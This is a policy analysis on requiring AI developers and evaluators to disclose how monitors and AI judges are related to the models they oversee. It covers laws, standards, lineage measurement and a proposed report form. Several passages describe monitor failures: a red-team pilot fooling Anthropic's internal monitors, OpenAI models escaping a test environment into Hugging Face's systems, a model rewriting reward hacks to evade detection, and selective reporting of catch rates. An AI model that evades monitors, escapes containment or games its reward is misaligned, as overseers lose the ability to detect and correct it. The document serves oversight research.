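California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to name a model's base model, its teachers or its monitors.

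But several of its provisions concern the kind of oversight that monitors carry out. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer might conclude that its internal agents are safe because a monitor reviews everything they do. Its summary could omit how the monitor is related to those agents, even though the relationship is relevant to that conclusion.

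SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers can report deception only if someone notices it, which is less likely when the monitor shares a blind spot with the agent. An absence of incident reports would therefore be poor evidence that the monitor works.

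New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Like SB 53, it focuses on a developer's models and risk management, and does not separately require developers to report how a monitor is related to an agent.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted certain models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models, even if training them took much less computing power. To tell whether the law applied to a model, a developer would have needed to know which model it had been distilled from. Lawmakers have therefore already treated distillation as something a company can identify and document, though for a different purpose.

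### Proposals in Congress and from advocates

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares three federal proposals that would give the government more access to AI companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

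The proposals differ in how a regulator could learn about a monitor's lineage. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could ask during its review about the monitors and judges used to support a safety claim. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to read the relevant records without a formal report. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes it harder to predict what its regulator would ask for.

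Access of this kind could make a separate duty to disclose lineage less necessary, but individual officials would decide whether to ask about it, and some might never request a monitor's base model. Drafters of a lineage duty should compare it with the latest text of these bills and with the Senate disclosure measure of September 2026, so that developers don't have to report the same facts twice.

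Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies file confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research. Monitors related to the systems they monitor may matter most in this setting, because agents that do AI research work inside the company, often on models that outsiders have never seen. The reports could naturally include which model monitors those agents. California's existing summaries of internal risk could also include this information.

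### Standards for outside evaluators

The laws above mostly place duties on developers, but outside evaluators use AI judges too. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

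These provisions concern people and money. An evaluator could satisfy them and still grade an OpenAI model with another OpenAI model. The general duty to disclose conflicts of interest might cover an AI judge related to the model it grades, but an evaluator filling in the checklist may well not think of software as having a conflict. A regulator that wants to rely on AEF-1 should check whether the full standard includes a question about AI graders and propose one if it doesn't.

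*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's question about evaluators' employment is too narrow because it covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals normally look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

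Bak-Coleman's examples suggest that this is a practical problem. In an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, the answer to the checklist's employment question was "no", even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. However, the assessment's own disclosures section reported the talks, so readers could still find out about them, and the evaluators seem to have disclosed more than the checklist required.

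Goodfire is another example. In November 2026, OpenAI named it as one of the outside organisations that would assess OpenAI from within. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman considers this a loophole, but people who prefer disclosure to prohibition think such a standard should work this way, provided that someone reads the disclosure and acts on it.

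People involved in the forum had responded to an earlier post about its members' ties to the AI industry by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The criticism that followed is fair about the checklist but less convincing about AEF-1 as a whole, because evaluators must disclose any potential conflict of interest, whether or not a specific question covers it, and a job offer from the company under test is plainly a potential conflict.

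A lineage question could fail in the same way as the employment question. If a form asked only whether the monitor and the agent run on the same model, a developer that had trained the monitor on the agent's outputs could truthfully answer "no". The question would also have to cover how the monitor was developed.

Governments have also begun to write guidance for evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant for third-party evaluators, partly to make their results easier to compare. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. According to AISI, the document is the network's first guidance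 on best practice.

Comparability is a good reason to include the judge's identity in guidance of this kind. Two evaluators could put the same questions to the same model and report different scores because their judges came from different model families. As with AEF-1, a drafter should check whether the document has an explicit question about graders rather than assume either way. The guidance is voluntary, so even an explicit question would not create a legal duty.

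### How much developers disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures how much developers reveal about lineage. It scores companies on 100 items, and since 2025 one of these has been "model dependencies". A developer earns the point by disclosing every model that its own model directly depends on or derives from, along with the method, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation, or by clearly stating that there are none. This definition is broader than the EU's because it explicitly covers distillation and includes models that were never on the market.

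*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of 13 companies a point for disclosing their models' dependencies. Six companies scored zero on all four items about the model itself, including this one: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The seven that scored must therefore be AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. The scores cover models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and predate the AI Office's power to enforce the EU rules.

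A point for dependencies doesn't guarantee a complete account of a model's teacher models. Anthropic earned that point, its only one for information about Claude 4 itself, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that the company would not name its main sources of synthetic data, saying this information was proprietary. The index's sample answer on synthetic data sources is one sentence, in which an imaginary developer names an earlier model and an early version of its current one. Such an answer is easy to write, so the main obstacle seems to be commercial secrecy rather than paperwork.

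None of the 100 items covers which AI models monitor a company's systems or grade its tests. A few could reveal a grader indirectly, because a developer that publishes the code and prompts for an AI-graded evaluation would normally reveal which model graded it. But only IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce its risk evaluations.

The index's own research involved a relation that a lineage report would include. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help collect evidence on six companies that had not submitted their own reports. The agent ran on Claude 4, and one of the six companies was Anthropic, which was scored on Claude 4. Wan and colleagues disclosed this in their methods description. They also had people search for the same evidence and review everything the agent found, which is a sensible safeguard when a model helps to assess its own developer.

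Voluntary disclosure can also decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of this drop may be due to changes in the test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and some of the others had become stricter. Participation is easier to compare, and it also fell. Of the companies that the index's researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some of those that declined cited reasons such as a lack of time. A regulator that needs lineage information about every major developer can't count on voluntary disclosure to provide it.

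### Disclosure from one release to the next

Even developers that publish a lot about their models don't always carry this information over to the next version. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's items to 41 releases from 17 families of open models. They considered only pretraining. Seventeen of the 41 releases earned the point for model dependencies:

| Type of release | Met the "model dependencies" item | Share |
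|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model, but with limited access to its data and code) | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Open source or reproducible (substantial access to data and code as well) | 9 of 14 | 64% |
| All | 17 of 41 | 41% |

Some of the other 24 releases may have no parent model. Developers train many base models from scratch, and a developer that did so without explicitly saying so would score zero. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model has no parent or the developer chose not to name it. A form that required an explicit "none" would remove this ambiguity with almost no extra work.

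The figures may overstate how well AI models in general are documented. Islam and Zaman normally included only releases with a technical report from the developer, which favours well-documented models. They excluded all closed models, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably use them for much of their monitoring. The study also covers only pretraining, not the later fine-tuning that turns a base model into a monitor.

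Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, developers gained 28 points and lost 38. OLMo 3, an open-source model, scored 17 out of 24, the same as its predecessor OLMo 2, but it had gained three points and lost three others, including the one for model dependencies. Developers lost a point when the material on the new release no longer met the requirement, even if they hadn't withdrawn a document. Often this was because nobody had stated whether an earlier description still applied.

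Islam and Zaman recommend that each release include a short record of which earlier descriptions still hold and which have changed. This would be especially useful for monitors, because a company might replace the model behind a monitor several times a year. A lineage report from January could be wrong by June even if the monitor's name and instructions stayed the same.

The study also shows that disclosing a grader can take little effort. Islam and Zaman used GPT-5.6 to extract evidence and suggest scores, which they checked themselves. They named the model and its reasoning setting in a few words and printed the main instructions they gave it.

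### Coverage by instrument

| Instrument | Who reports to whom | Lineage | Link between monitor and monitored system | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU *Model Documentation Form* | Developer to business customers, and to regulators on request | Earlier models on the market, and models that generated synthetic data | No | Voluntary form for a duty in force |
| EU public summary | Developer to the public | Earlier models on the market, and models whose outputs it trained on | Only for graders used in training | In force |
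| California SB 53 | Large developer to the public and the state | No | No, but covers risks to oversight | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer to the public and the state | No separate duty | No separate duty | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Developer to a new federal regulator | Not among the main provisions | Not among the main provisions | Proposed |
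| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Developer to the government, in confidence | Could be added | Could be added | Proposed |
| AEF-1 | Evaluator to readers of the evaluation | Main conflict rules cover people and money | Check full text | Voluntary |
| International network's guidance | Guidance for third-party evaluators | Check full text | Check full text | Voluntary |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Developer to the public | All models that a model derives from | No | Voluntary |

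## Deciding which relationships must be reported

If a form just asked whether a monitor and an agent have "shared lineage", companies would interpret the question differently. One might count only a common base model, while another might count every website that both developers had scraped. A workable form needs items that a company can fill in from its own records, that different companies would understand the same way, and that are relevant to favouritism or shared mistakes.

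### What AI bills of materials already record

Software companies already keep similar records, called software bills of materials, which list a program's components and where they came from. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can check its lists to see whether its products contain that component. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and their dependencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026).

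The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The list includes each model's version, the date of its last update and a hash (a short code calculated from the model's files, which changes if the files change). It also covers lineage, including earlier models that the developer used for fine-tuning or distillation. For datasets, it covers the suppliers, the labelling and how any synthetic data was made. None of the elements identifies one model as another's monitor, although a company could note this where it describes how data flows through a system. A lineage report could therefore consist of two bills of materials and a statement that one model monitors the other.

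Hugging Face uses an even simpler format. According to its *Model Cards*, a publisher names a model's parent in one line of metadata, or lists several parents for a merged model. The site then usually works out whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the original weights), a compressed copy or a merge. It has no category for models trained on a teacher model's outputs.

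These formats take little effort to fill in, but the results often contain little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. Every required field had an entry, but these fields hold details such as the file format and a serial number. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but just 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Several fields, including the one for information about training, were empty in every bill, probably because of the tool's limits more than the publishers' habits.

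Lineage information is often missing too. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 167,089 of the models it covers (52.7%) have no stated method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or compression.

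Many of these publishers are hobbyists with no obligation to document anything, so a legal duty would presumably leave fewer blanks. But it could also produce a lot of placeholder text. Empty answers are harder to give when an item requires names, versions and numbers. For example, "trained on diverse, high-quality data" would pass as a description, but not as the name of a teacher model.

### Why "same developer" and "any shared data" are poor questions

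A company can say in seconds whether its monitor and its agent come from the same developer, and outsiders can usually check the answer. But the question misses some close relations and treats distant ones as close. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 250 prompts, mostly about facts, to 32 open models. For each prompt, they recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest as the next token, measured near the model's final layer. The similarity between two models' lists, A and B, is

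J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists with 10 tokens in common contain 30 different tokens between them, so their similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Wu and colleagues averaged this similarity over the prompts and subtracted the overlap between lists for different prompts, which corrects for tokens that are common everywhere.

| Documented relation | Pairs | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, but no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
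| One model fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same model line, different sizes | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relation | 418 | 0.17 |

Each of the three pairs in the second row is a DeepSeek model and the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek built it from. A form that covered only whether two models share a developer would record "no" for all three pairs, even though they are more alike than the average pair from a single developer. The study measures how similar the models' outputs are, not whether they make the same mistakes, and the top two rows contain only three pairs each. The ranges also overlap, so the averages can't be used to classify an individual pair.

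Asking about "any shared data" has the opposite problem, because almost every pair of models would have to answer "yes" on the basis of public web text alone. Shared data still matters when two models train on essentially the same collection. The three models in the top row all come from the Pythia family, but Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in models that other organisations had trained on the same public dataset, the Pile. Those models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.43 with Pythia, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. A form should therefore ask whether two models share a main training corpus or a particular named dataset, and ignore scattered overlap.

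### Which items to include, and where to set thresholds

Every report should give the exact model and version of both the monitor and the system it monitors. This information is easy to provide and needs no threshold. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, note that the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the version and prompt of any AI judge, but not how the judge is related to the model it grades. A company that rents its monitor should record the version that the provider reports back, since Yang sometimes received an older Claude model than the one requested. The report should also state whether the monitor reviews actions in a new conversation, because Khullar and colleagues found that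 this can matter more than whether the two models are the same.

The form should include the base model because models with the same base can share blind spots and pass traits to each other more easily. A developer knows which weights it started training from, but it's harder to decide how much further training a model needs before it stops counting as a descendant. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the total computing power went into the Kimi base.

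If a rule covered only base models that accounted for at least half of the computing power used in training, Cursor could leave Kimi out. The G7 list refers to components "largely derived from" others, which also leaves it unclear whether Kimi must be listed. The amount of computing power is also a poor guide to whether blind spots survive. Karne's fine-tuning removed most of one by targeting it, while a longer training run on unrelated material might leave it intact. The simplest rule has no threshold. If training started from another model's weights, the company lists that model and can add how much training followed. Unreleased base models should have an internal code that stays the same in every report, so that a regulator can see when two models were built from the same one.

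A distilled model, or student, is trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher. The two may share no weights, so disclosure rules need a separate item for teachers. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score, calculated from models' weights, that identifies fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants but not distilled models. In the preference-leakage experiments, judges also favoured students trained on their own outputs far more than students trained on the outputs of other models in the judge's family. Companies usually know which models they used to generate training data, but they may not know who or what wrote the data they downloaded or bought.

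Li and colleagues found no share of teacher-written data below which the bias vanished, so any cut-off for teachers is a matter of convenience. A company could name every model that wrote or labelled at least 1% of the examples used in fine-tuning, and give each one's share as 1–10%, 10–50% or more than 50%. It should count examples rather than tokens, because a token count would miss teachers that only supply labels. If a monitor learns from transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, and another model labels each one "harmful" or "harmless" with a single token, that teacher wrote 0.05% of the tokens but supplied every label. According to Failure First, a small independent project that tests AI safety, one of the judges for the StrongREJECT benchmark is a Gemma model trained in this way, on labels from GPT-4 Turbo.

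Merging is the easiest relationship to document, because whoever merges models has to choose which ones to combine and in what proportions. The list is normally short, so a company can name every model on it. Bin Adil and Aamir even recovered one merged model's published proportions to within 0.011 from samples of its weights.

The form should also list any AI judge that assigned rewards during training. Suppose a company uses one model to grade an agent's attempts in training and later uses the same model to monitor the agent. Training has then rewarded the agent for whatever this model scores highly, including any misconduct it fails to detect. The company can find the grader's name in the training settings. This item should cover models that scored or ranked the final model's answers, but not simple filters that remove spam or detect a text's language.

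The last candidate is fine-tuning or reward data that both models share. If a company trains its agent and its monitor on the same examples of acceptable behaviour, one wrong label could teach both that borrowing a colleague's password is fine. Studies of related models rarely isolate this effect, so the case for requiring companies to report shared data rests more on reasoning than on measurement. This information is also the hardest to obtain, since Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects companies are most secretive about.

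A reasonable limit is to ask only about data and written rules that taught both models which behaviour is acceptable, not data that taught general skills such as arithmetic. The company wouldn't need to hand over the data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends linking a bill of materials to datasets without including their contents. A name and a hash would be enough to show that two models used the same file. But editing a single example changes the hash, so the company should keep the dataset's name the same across versions.

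### Hard cases

Developers couldn't complete the teacher item if it covered every paragraph of web text that another model wrote. It could instead cover only sources the developer chose. A developer that scrapes a billion pages wouldn't report the chatbots that wrote some of them, because it didn't choose those chatbots. If it downloads a collection of chatbot conversations, however, it has chosen to use model outputs and should name the dataset, as well as the chatbot if the dataset's documentation identifies it.

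Data from vendors is harder to trace, because a contractor paid to write examples may use a chatbot without saying so. The company can ask the vendor which models wrote or labelled the data, and it can require an answer in future contracts. For older data, the company may have to answer "unknown", which the G7 list allows for some fields, such as a model's version when the producer doesn't supply one. To keep "unknown" from becoming an easy way to avoid the question, the form could require the company to state whom it asked and when.

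Some suppliers don't name their base model. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, and this came out only after Kimi employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's co-founder called the omission "a miss". A customer that used Composer 2 as an agent and Kimi K2.5 as its monitor could have honestly reported that the two models were unrelated. The form therefore needs separate answers for "none" and "not disclosed by the supplier".

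Companies might update a monitor every week, and filing a full report each time would be wasteful. But documentation tends to get worse if nobody maintains it, as Islam and Zaman found for successive releases of open models. A company could file a full report once, keep a dated log of later versions, and file again only when an answer changes. If it updated its monitor 52 times in a year and changed the base model or a teacher model in three of those updates, it would file three new reports and add 49 lines to the log.

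A company that combines several models needs to write only one record for each model instead of a report for each monitor-agent pair, because software can compare the records to find how the models are related. If four monitors all watch three agents, the company writes seven records instead of 12 reports. If a product sends different requests to different models, the company should list every model that might handle a request.

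### A scale of five relations

The answers could be sorted into five classes:

| Relation | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Same model | Both run on the same weights, including compressed copies and copies with different instructions |
| Shared weights | One was trained from the other, or both descend from the same base or merged model |
| Trained on outputs | One model, or an ancestor of it, wrote training data for the other or graded it in training, or a third model did this for both |
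| Common data or developer | Both have the same developer, main training corpus or data about acceptable behaviour |
| None found | The records show none of the relations above |

A pair can belong to several classes, and the report should list them all. It can also mark any class "incomplete" to show that a missing answer could reveal another relation. Compressed copies count as the same model because compression changes little. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, even heavily compressed models resembled their originals more than any two different models resembled each other.

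The order of the classes is only a rough guide. Evidence on judges and on similar outputs suggests that "shared weights" and "trained on outputs" usually matter more than a common developer. But no one has ranked the classes by how many violations a monitor misses, so regulators shouldn't treat the order as a risk score.

Software should assign the class from the other answers, because people filling in the form may convince themselves that a relationship doesn't count. Failure First has proposed a disclosure card for AI judges and completed one for its own judge. One field records whether the judge's maker also produces any of the models under test. The project entered "false", but explained that DeepSeek made both the judge and one of the tested models. It considered the risk low because the judge was a much smaller, distilled version. That may be right, but anyone searching that field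 for conflicts would have missed this one.

### A one-page lineage report

The table shows the report for three invented cases. A large developer uses its own model, Watcher, to monitor its coding agent. An outside evaluator uses a company's older chatbot to grade that company's new one. A small firm rents a coding agent and monitors it with Guard, which the firm distilled from an open-weight model.

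| Item | Large developer | Outside evaluator | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under review | Coding agent, build 5.2 | Chatbot 3.0 | Rented coding agent, version 2.1 |
| Monitor or judge | Watcher, build 14 | Chatbot 2.4 | Guard 1.3 |
| What it reviews | Commands, results and reasoning, in a new conversation | One question and answer at a time, in a new conversation | Commands and results, in a new conversation |
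| Base models | B17 (unreleased) for both | Not disclosed | Agent: not disclosed. Guard: an open model with 3 billion parameters |
| Merged models | None | Not disclosed | Agent: not disclosed. Guard: none |
| Teachers and their share of examples | Agent: none. Watcher: agent build 5.1 (more than 50%) | Not disclosed | Agent: not disclosed. Guard: an open model with 70 billion parameters (more than 50%) |
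| Graders used in training | Agent: Watcher build 11. Watcher: none | Not disclosed | Agent: not disclosed. Guard: none |
| Common corpus or data about acceptable behaviour | B17's pretraining corpus; conduct dataset, version 9 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Relation | Shared weights; trained on outputs; common data or developer | Common data or developer (incomplete) | None found (incomplete) |
| Missing answers | None | Asked the company on 2 November; no reply yet | Asked the supplier on 9 November; it declined |
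| Change since last report | New teacher for Watcher | First report | New version of the agent |

The large developer has the most relations to report but probably the easiest form to complete, since its training records contain nearly all the answers. The entry for graders may be the most important. An earlier build of Watcher rewarded the agent during training, so the agent may have learned habits that Watcher doesn't flag. A form that asked only whether the two systems share a developer would have recorded a "yes" and omitted this detail.

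The evaluator can report little more than the versions, the judge's task and the fact that the same company developed both the judge and the chatbot. That company knows the rest, so a duty on evaluators alone would produce many incomplete forms. Letting evaluators pass the unanswered questions to the company under test would make more sense. Even an incomplete report has some value, because a reader can see that the judge and the chatbot come from the same company and ask the evaluator to regrade a sample with another judge.

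The small firm can describe Guard but not the agent Guard monitors. If the supplier later revealed that it had built the agent from the same 70-billion-parameter model whose outputs were used to train Guard, the reported relation would change from "none found" to "trained on outputs", although neither Guard nor the agent had changed. The firm can copy the public documentation for the two open models. It shouldn't have to investigate what their developers left out, as long as it marks the gaps.

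This kind of paperwork can still fail if people have to fill it in by hand. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have historically been slow to adopt such forms, and they found that 96.5% of the evaluation results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. A large developer could have its training software write most of the report. A small firm with one monitor would probably need an afternoon to copy a few names and versions, and longer to get replies from its suppliers.

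## Choosing what the rule requires

A lineage report improves oversight only if somebody acts on it, so a rule has to specify who receives the report and what must happen next. From weakest to strongest, the options are no new duty, a voluntary standard, a confidential report, a public statement, a duty to measure how the monitor and agent fail together, a duty to add an unrelated check, and a ban on related monitors.

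### Leaving it to companies

Adding no new duty puts no extra burden on companies, and it is easier to defend than it was a year ago. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that a monitor was much less likely to review it. The system also missed calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts), and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors. METR found these faults without a lineage rule, and the first two were unrelated to lineage.

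But a company can narrow any access it grants voluntarily. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Unless rules require disclosure, outsiders have to judge safety claims without knowing where the monitors came from.

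A voluntary standard would at least give companies a common set of questions. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for evaluations, with entries for who did the testing, what access they had and how others reviewed the work. Companies can put these entries in an existing system card, and a section on lineage would fit easily. The obvious way for companies to game such a standard is to answer only the questions they are comfortable answering. Companies may also help to write the questions. OpenAI, for example, published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) partly because it hoped to inform new standards.

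Disclosures about models' written reasoning are a useful comparison. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) chose five indicators that developers could report, including the share of harmful actions that get past the monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported some but not all of the indicators, though together they had covered all five. The companies mostly used their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce or compare the results.

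When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The disclosure drew a lot of scrutiny, including questions from a US senator, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. That seems right, but the disclosure was still useful, because nobody outside the company could have objected to a decline they hadn't heard about.

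### Reporting in confidence

A mandatory report to a regulator or an accredited evaluator would cover companies that don't disclose voluntarily. It could also cover unreleased models that they would never describe in public. Preparing the report takes little work for a company that made both the monitor and the model it monitors. The recipient has more work to do, since it needs people who can understand the report and ask sensible follow-up questions.

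Auditing has a rule much like this. In 2008 the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, adopted Rule 3526. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) explains that the rule is meant to give a client's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit, enough information "to foster a robust discussion". Under the PCAOB's text, an audit firm must describe in writing every relationship with the client that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence" and discuss the possible effects with the committee. It must do this before accepting a new client and at least once a year afterwards.

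The open-ended wording is worth copying because a fixed list of relations will miss some. Who receives the disclosure matters even more, because an audit committee can replace an auditor whose answers it dislikes, but a regulator that only receives lineage reports can't replace a monitor.

The rule hasn't stopped auditors from breaking independence rules. In 2019 the PCAOB issued guidance for firms that had broken one but didn't think this disqualified them. It told such firms to summarise each violation for the audit committee, according to the guidance as quoted in *Audit Committees* (2019). The same year, Joe Mont wrote in Compliance Week that audit firms kept finding new ways to violate the rules, partly because they can make money by selling clients other services. The guidance still suggests a useful addition to a lineage report. A company that reports a close relation could also have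 to explain why it considers the monitor good enough.

A company could comply with a reporting duty by filing an accurate form and changing nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily this happens when enforcement is weak. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels, and it stopped random sampling.

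Shen and colleagues expect similar trouble with AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. The law names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, which a large AI developer would hardly notice. They argue that a disclosure law needs penalties in proportion to the violation and one agency with clear responsibility and enough money to enforce it.

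Outside auditors could help read lineage reports. GovAI notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The same auditor could receive the lineage report, provided it is independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, suggests a minimum standard of independence, under which AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds.

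### Publishing the relation

A company could instead publish only the class of relation, for example by adding "monitor and agent share weights" to a system card. This would take almost no effort to write and would let researchers see how common each relation is. It would also hurt the reputation of every company with a related monitor, however well the monitor works.

It is less clear who could use the information. A customer choosing a coding agent has no say in which model watches the developer's internal agents. Shen and colleagues call this an impact gap, in which companies disclose information but nobody's behaviour changes. They recommend writing disclosures for people who can interpret them, such as journalists, academics and non-profits. Evaluators and researchers could probably make the most use of disclosures about lineage.

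Public labels can also lead companies to over-report. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the lower risk of being penalized for over-reporting. A cautious lawyer could likewise advise a company to tick every relation on the lineage form. The form should require names and versions for each relation, so that ticking every box takes more work than answering accurately.

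Companies might also switch to a worse but unrelated monitor to make their disclosure look better. A public statement should include the monitor's catch rate so that readers would notice that the new monitor is worse.

### Catch rates as an alternative to lineage

If a catch rate has to appear anyway, the rule may not need to mention lineage, which is only a proxy for shared failures. A monitor that catches 98% of harmful actions is good and one that catches 40% is bad, however closely either is related to the agent. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues for measurement on the grounds that performance figures could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and of what kind.

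An incident in July 2026 supports this objection. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but GovAI explains that OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests involved. Checking the monitors' coverage might have made a difference, but even a perfect lineage report would not have.

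But a catch rate depends heavily on the test. AISI found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. GovAI reports that Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task). Anthropic then let a model read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks, and about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic reasonably considers that test unrealistically hard, but a company that reports only the result of the easier test gives readers a much more favorable impression of its monitors.

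A company can also choose the figure it likes best. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that predict things about people, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Models with about the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, so a lender could train hundreds and keep one that rejects a particular applicant. Among models whose error was within 1% of a reference model's, the researchers could find one that reversed the decision for 12.8% of people in one credit dataset and 48.5% in a smaller one. Requiring the models to do well on several measures reduced these figures to 9.3% and 35.0%.

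An audit that covers all the code and data won't detect this. Auditors who retrain the chosen model will get exactly the model that the company described, because the manipulation happened when the company chose it. Chou and colleagues compared the different levels of disclosure:

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
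| The above, plus the chance to test the model | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The above, plus a search plan filed in advance | Caught | Caught |

They also examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards for high-stakes models, and none required companies to file such a plan.

The same trick would work with monitors. Suppose a monitor really catches 80% of attacks, and a company tests it on 20 different sets of 100 attacks. The results would typically vary by about four points in either direction, and the best of the 20 would be around 87%. The company could publish only that result without saying anything false. A lineage report wouldn't expose this either, since it describes the monitor and not the tests the company left out.

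Even an honest test covers only the kinds of attack that its designers thought of. If a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate p on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, because

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 when p ≈ 0.01

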